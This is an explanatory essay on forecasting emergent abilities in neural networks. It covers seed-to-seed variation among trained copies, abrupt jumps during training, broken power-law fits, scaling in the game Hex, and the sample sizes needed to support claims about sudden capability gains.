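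The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer measure. A sum with four of its five digits right is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, so usefulness jumps even if the share of correct digits rises smoothly. A forecaster should still track the finer measure, because it may show the improvement earlier.

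Even with better measures, forecasts often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple curve in the pretraining loss on only 18 of them. The others showed sudden improvement, noise, no trend or a decline. The pattern also depended on the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one group's results but improved predictably in another's. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes such forecasting as an unsolved problem, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether abilities emerge suddenly.

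### When only some trained copies succeed

Scaling curves usually show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at each size, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. For one task, they trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

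At many model sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful copies and the average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A gradual rise in the share of copies that succeed can look like a jump. Suppose the share is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. An experimenter who trains one copy at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and luck determines where it appears. Otherwise, the results would usually switch back and forth between success and failure as size increases.

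Models with eight attention heads per layer also showed a real threshold at three layers. None with fewer layers learned the task, and a cluster of successful copies appeared abruptly at three. Most three-layer copies still failed, so a curve based on one copy per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. The average fell because a smaller share of the copies succeeded, though those that did kept improving throughout. From the averages alone, it would have seemed that making the models wider hurt performance.

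Training hundreds of large language models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a small existing one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with new random values in its last attention layer and output layer. They trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, almost every copy scored near zero because it didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and with more than 20%, every copy scored at around chance or better. When they used a model three times as large, no copies failed at 10%. The copies shared most of their weights, and the successful ones had mainly learned to name one of the options, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how large models gain harder abilities.

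### What an average of 0.5 can mean

If ten copies have an average success rate of 0.5, all ten may succeed half the time, or five may always succeed and five always fail. More training might help every copy in the first case, while in the second a developer could keep one that always succeeds.

To tell these apart, the experimenter should test every copy on the same instances and plot each copy's score. If every copy has a true success rate of 50%, their scores on 100 independent instances will have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so nearly all will fall between 40% and 60%. In the other case, none will score near 50%. Testing only one copy isn't enough. With 10,000 instances, the standard error of its score is at most half a point, but that score may still be 50 points from the average for copies of its size.

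A standard deviation well above 5 points shows that the copies differ, but their scores could be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hartigan's dip test checks whether the scores form separate clusters. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the scores and the closest distribution with a single peak, then compares that gap with the one expected by chance.

All-or-nothing scoring can create clusters as well as jumps. On a 40-token answer, a copy that gets 90% of tokens right succeeds 1% of the time, and one that gets 99% right succeeds 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with continuous measures. For addition, the clusters remained when they used the loss on the worst token of each answer. The clusters also remained in the loss of the Qwen copies trained with 10% MMLU questions (dip test, p < 0.001).

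### Jumps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual copies of Pythia, a family of small language models with versions saved at many points in training. They studied ten copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten copies at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between copies of the same size.

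Within a copy, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions, usually 1,000 training steps apart out of 143,000. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring can't explain the jump. The researchers then put the attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on) of up to 16 attention heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. This restored most of the gain, which is good evidence that learning these patterns caused the jump. The main results come from single prompts. An ability that combines many such skills could still improve smoothly if the model learned those skills at different times.

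*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar mix of chance and regularity. Among three copies of a model at each of six sizes, the point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 training steps, but every copy learned the easy tasks first.

### Curves with a break

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such changes with a smoothly broken power law. With one break, it is

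*y* = *a* + *b* *x*^(−*c*₀) × ( 1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*) )^(−*c*₁*f*)

Here *y* is usually an error or loss and *x* is the resource. The constant *a* is the level that *y* approaches with unlimited resources, and *b* sets the height of the curve. If *a* is zero, the curve on logarithmic axes has slope −*c*₀ well before the break and −(*c*₀ + *c*₁) well after it. The break is at *d*, and a smaller *f* makes it sharper. Each additional break multiplies the second term by another factor of the same form, with its own three constants.

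Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest-scale results from the fitting data and keeping the version of the formula that predicts them best. Their formula made better predictions than each of four simpler formulas on 69% of a set of image tasks and 75% of a set of language tasks.

A sharp break beyond the data, however, leaves almost no trace in earlier results. For example, if *c*₀ = 0.1, *c*₁ = 0.9 and the break is at *x* = 1,000, a gradual break (*f* = 1) lowers the error at *x* = 500 by 31%. A sharp break (*f* = 0.1) lowers it by less than 0.01%, which no realistic experiment could detect. Curves with a sharp break at 1,000, a sharp break at a million or no break would therefore fit data up to *x* = 500 equally well.

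Caballero and colleagues used four-digit addition to demonstrate the problem. They trained small transformers on 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged the results of more than 1,000 copies at each dataset size. The curve turned sharply downwards at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of it only with data up to at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to 415. Training more copies to reduce noise can therefore make the prediction possible earlier, but no earlier than about the break.

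### Training and board size in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied the resource and the environment together. The study used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. He trained about 200 models, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

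Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other and calculated Elo ratings, with perfect play set to zero. For each board, the highest rating reached with each amount of training compute gives a curve called the compute frontier. It starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part,

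Elo = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430*s* − 4,400

where *C* is training compute in arithmetic operations and *s* is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds 510 points. Doubling it adds about 150, enough to win 70% of games against the weaker agent. Each extra row costs 430 points, which takes about seven times as much compute to recover. Perfect play thus needs about 10^11 operations on a 3×3 board and over 10^16 on a 9×9 board.

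Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the frontiers on larger ones well, and each additional board size in the fit reduced the error. A researcher could therefore have estimated the compute needed for 9×9 boards from small-board experiments that used much less compute.

Training could also replace search. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. For example, an agent that examined four positions per move could match one that examined 64 but had a tenth of the training. This trade-off ends once the agent examines only one position per move.

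Jones wondered whether performance would jump at some amount of compute or some board size and found no jump at either, but the design made jumps hard to see. The frontier keeps only the best result at each amount of compute, so it leaves out copies that failed. The Elo scale also stretches out differences between low win rates. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, an agent's chance of beating a perfect player would rise from 0.02% to 0.3%, then 5%, then 50%, so someone who recorded only wins would probably report a sudden breakthrough at the end.

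According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Regular scaling is less certain outside two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes earlier work on single agents, in which average reward changed too unevenly with compute to predict easily.

### Similar experiments with language models

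Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, ran a language-model counterpart to the Hex experiment. Their program generates logic puzzles in which the model has to find the one conclusion that follows from a list of facts and rules. They varied the depth of the proof and the kinds of rules allowed, then measured how many steps of reinforcement learning a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. For a proof of depth *D*,

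training steps ∝ *D*^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 with simple "if-then" rules and 2.60 with the richest set, which also included "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training with the simple rules and six times as much with the richest set. The fit was close at every level of richness, with no sign of a depth at which training stopped working. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long proofs are not a fundamental limit of these models. That is reasonable for the depths they tested, but the trend could still break sharply at greater depths. Richer rules may also make a proof larger at the same depth, so the exponent may partly reflect the amount of work.

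For agents that use tools, *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made existing benchmarks harder over repeated rounds. Success rates fell in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On Claw-Eval-Live, Claude Opus 5 fell from 87% to 29% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 83% to 6%, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 23. Testing only on the easier version would have missed most of this difference. But the two models are separate products, so comparing them can't show how much extra training offsets a given increase in complexity, as the Hex results do.

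Predictions for large training runs also need regular checking. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to reinforcement-learning results. Both matched the data almost perfectly and predicted mathematics scores well at up to twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

### How many sizes, copies and runs a claim needs

A curve with one break has six constants, so checking the fit requires at least seven sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the curve to results from seven GPT-3 sizes and tested it on an eighth, the largest. This worked for some tasks, but results on others varied so much between copies that the fit would have needed considerably more points. A sensible plan is to use about ten sizes, with at least three on each side of the suspected jump and steps no larger than a doubling near it. If neighbouring sizes differ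 tenfold, a gradual rise can look abrupt.

The number of copies depends on how rare success is. If each copy succeeds independently, these numbers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

| Share of copies that succeed | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies needed | 5 | 14 | 29 | 59 |

Measuring the share takes more copies. As with instances, detecting a 40-point rise takes about 25 copies of each size, and a 20-point rise about 100. Three copies are far too few, because one failure among three is compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 91%. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found that some copies of small models collapsed while others did well. It had only three to six copies per setting, so, as it acknowledges, it can't give a precise collapse rate.

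About 100 instances per copy are enough to separate clusters near 0 and 1. Showing that small models lack an ability entirely takes more, because an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The experimenter should also record partial credit or the probability of the right answer, and use fresh copies to confirm any jump that a search finds.

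Testing 25 separately trained copies of each of ten model sizes on 100 instances per copy takes 25,000 runs. That is manageable for small models, but the experimenter also has to train all 250 of them. Nobody will do that with the largest models, and developers normally release only one copy of each. Someone comparing two such models can report that one does the task and the other doesn't. To attribute the difference to size, they would also need evidence that another copy of the smaller model would probably have failed too.
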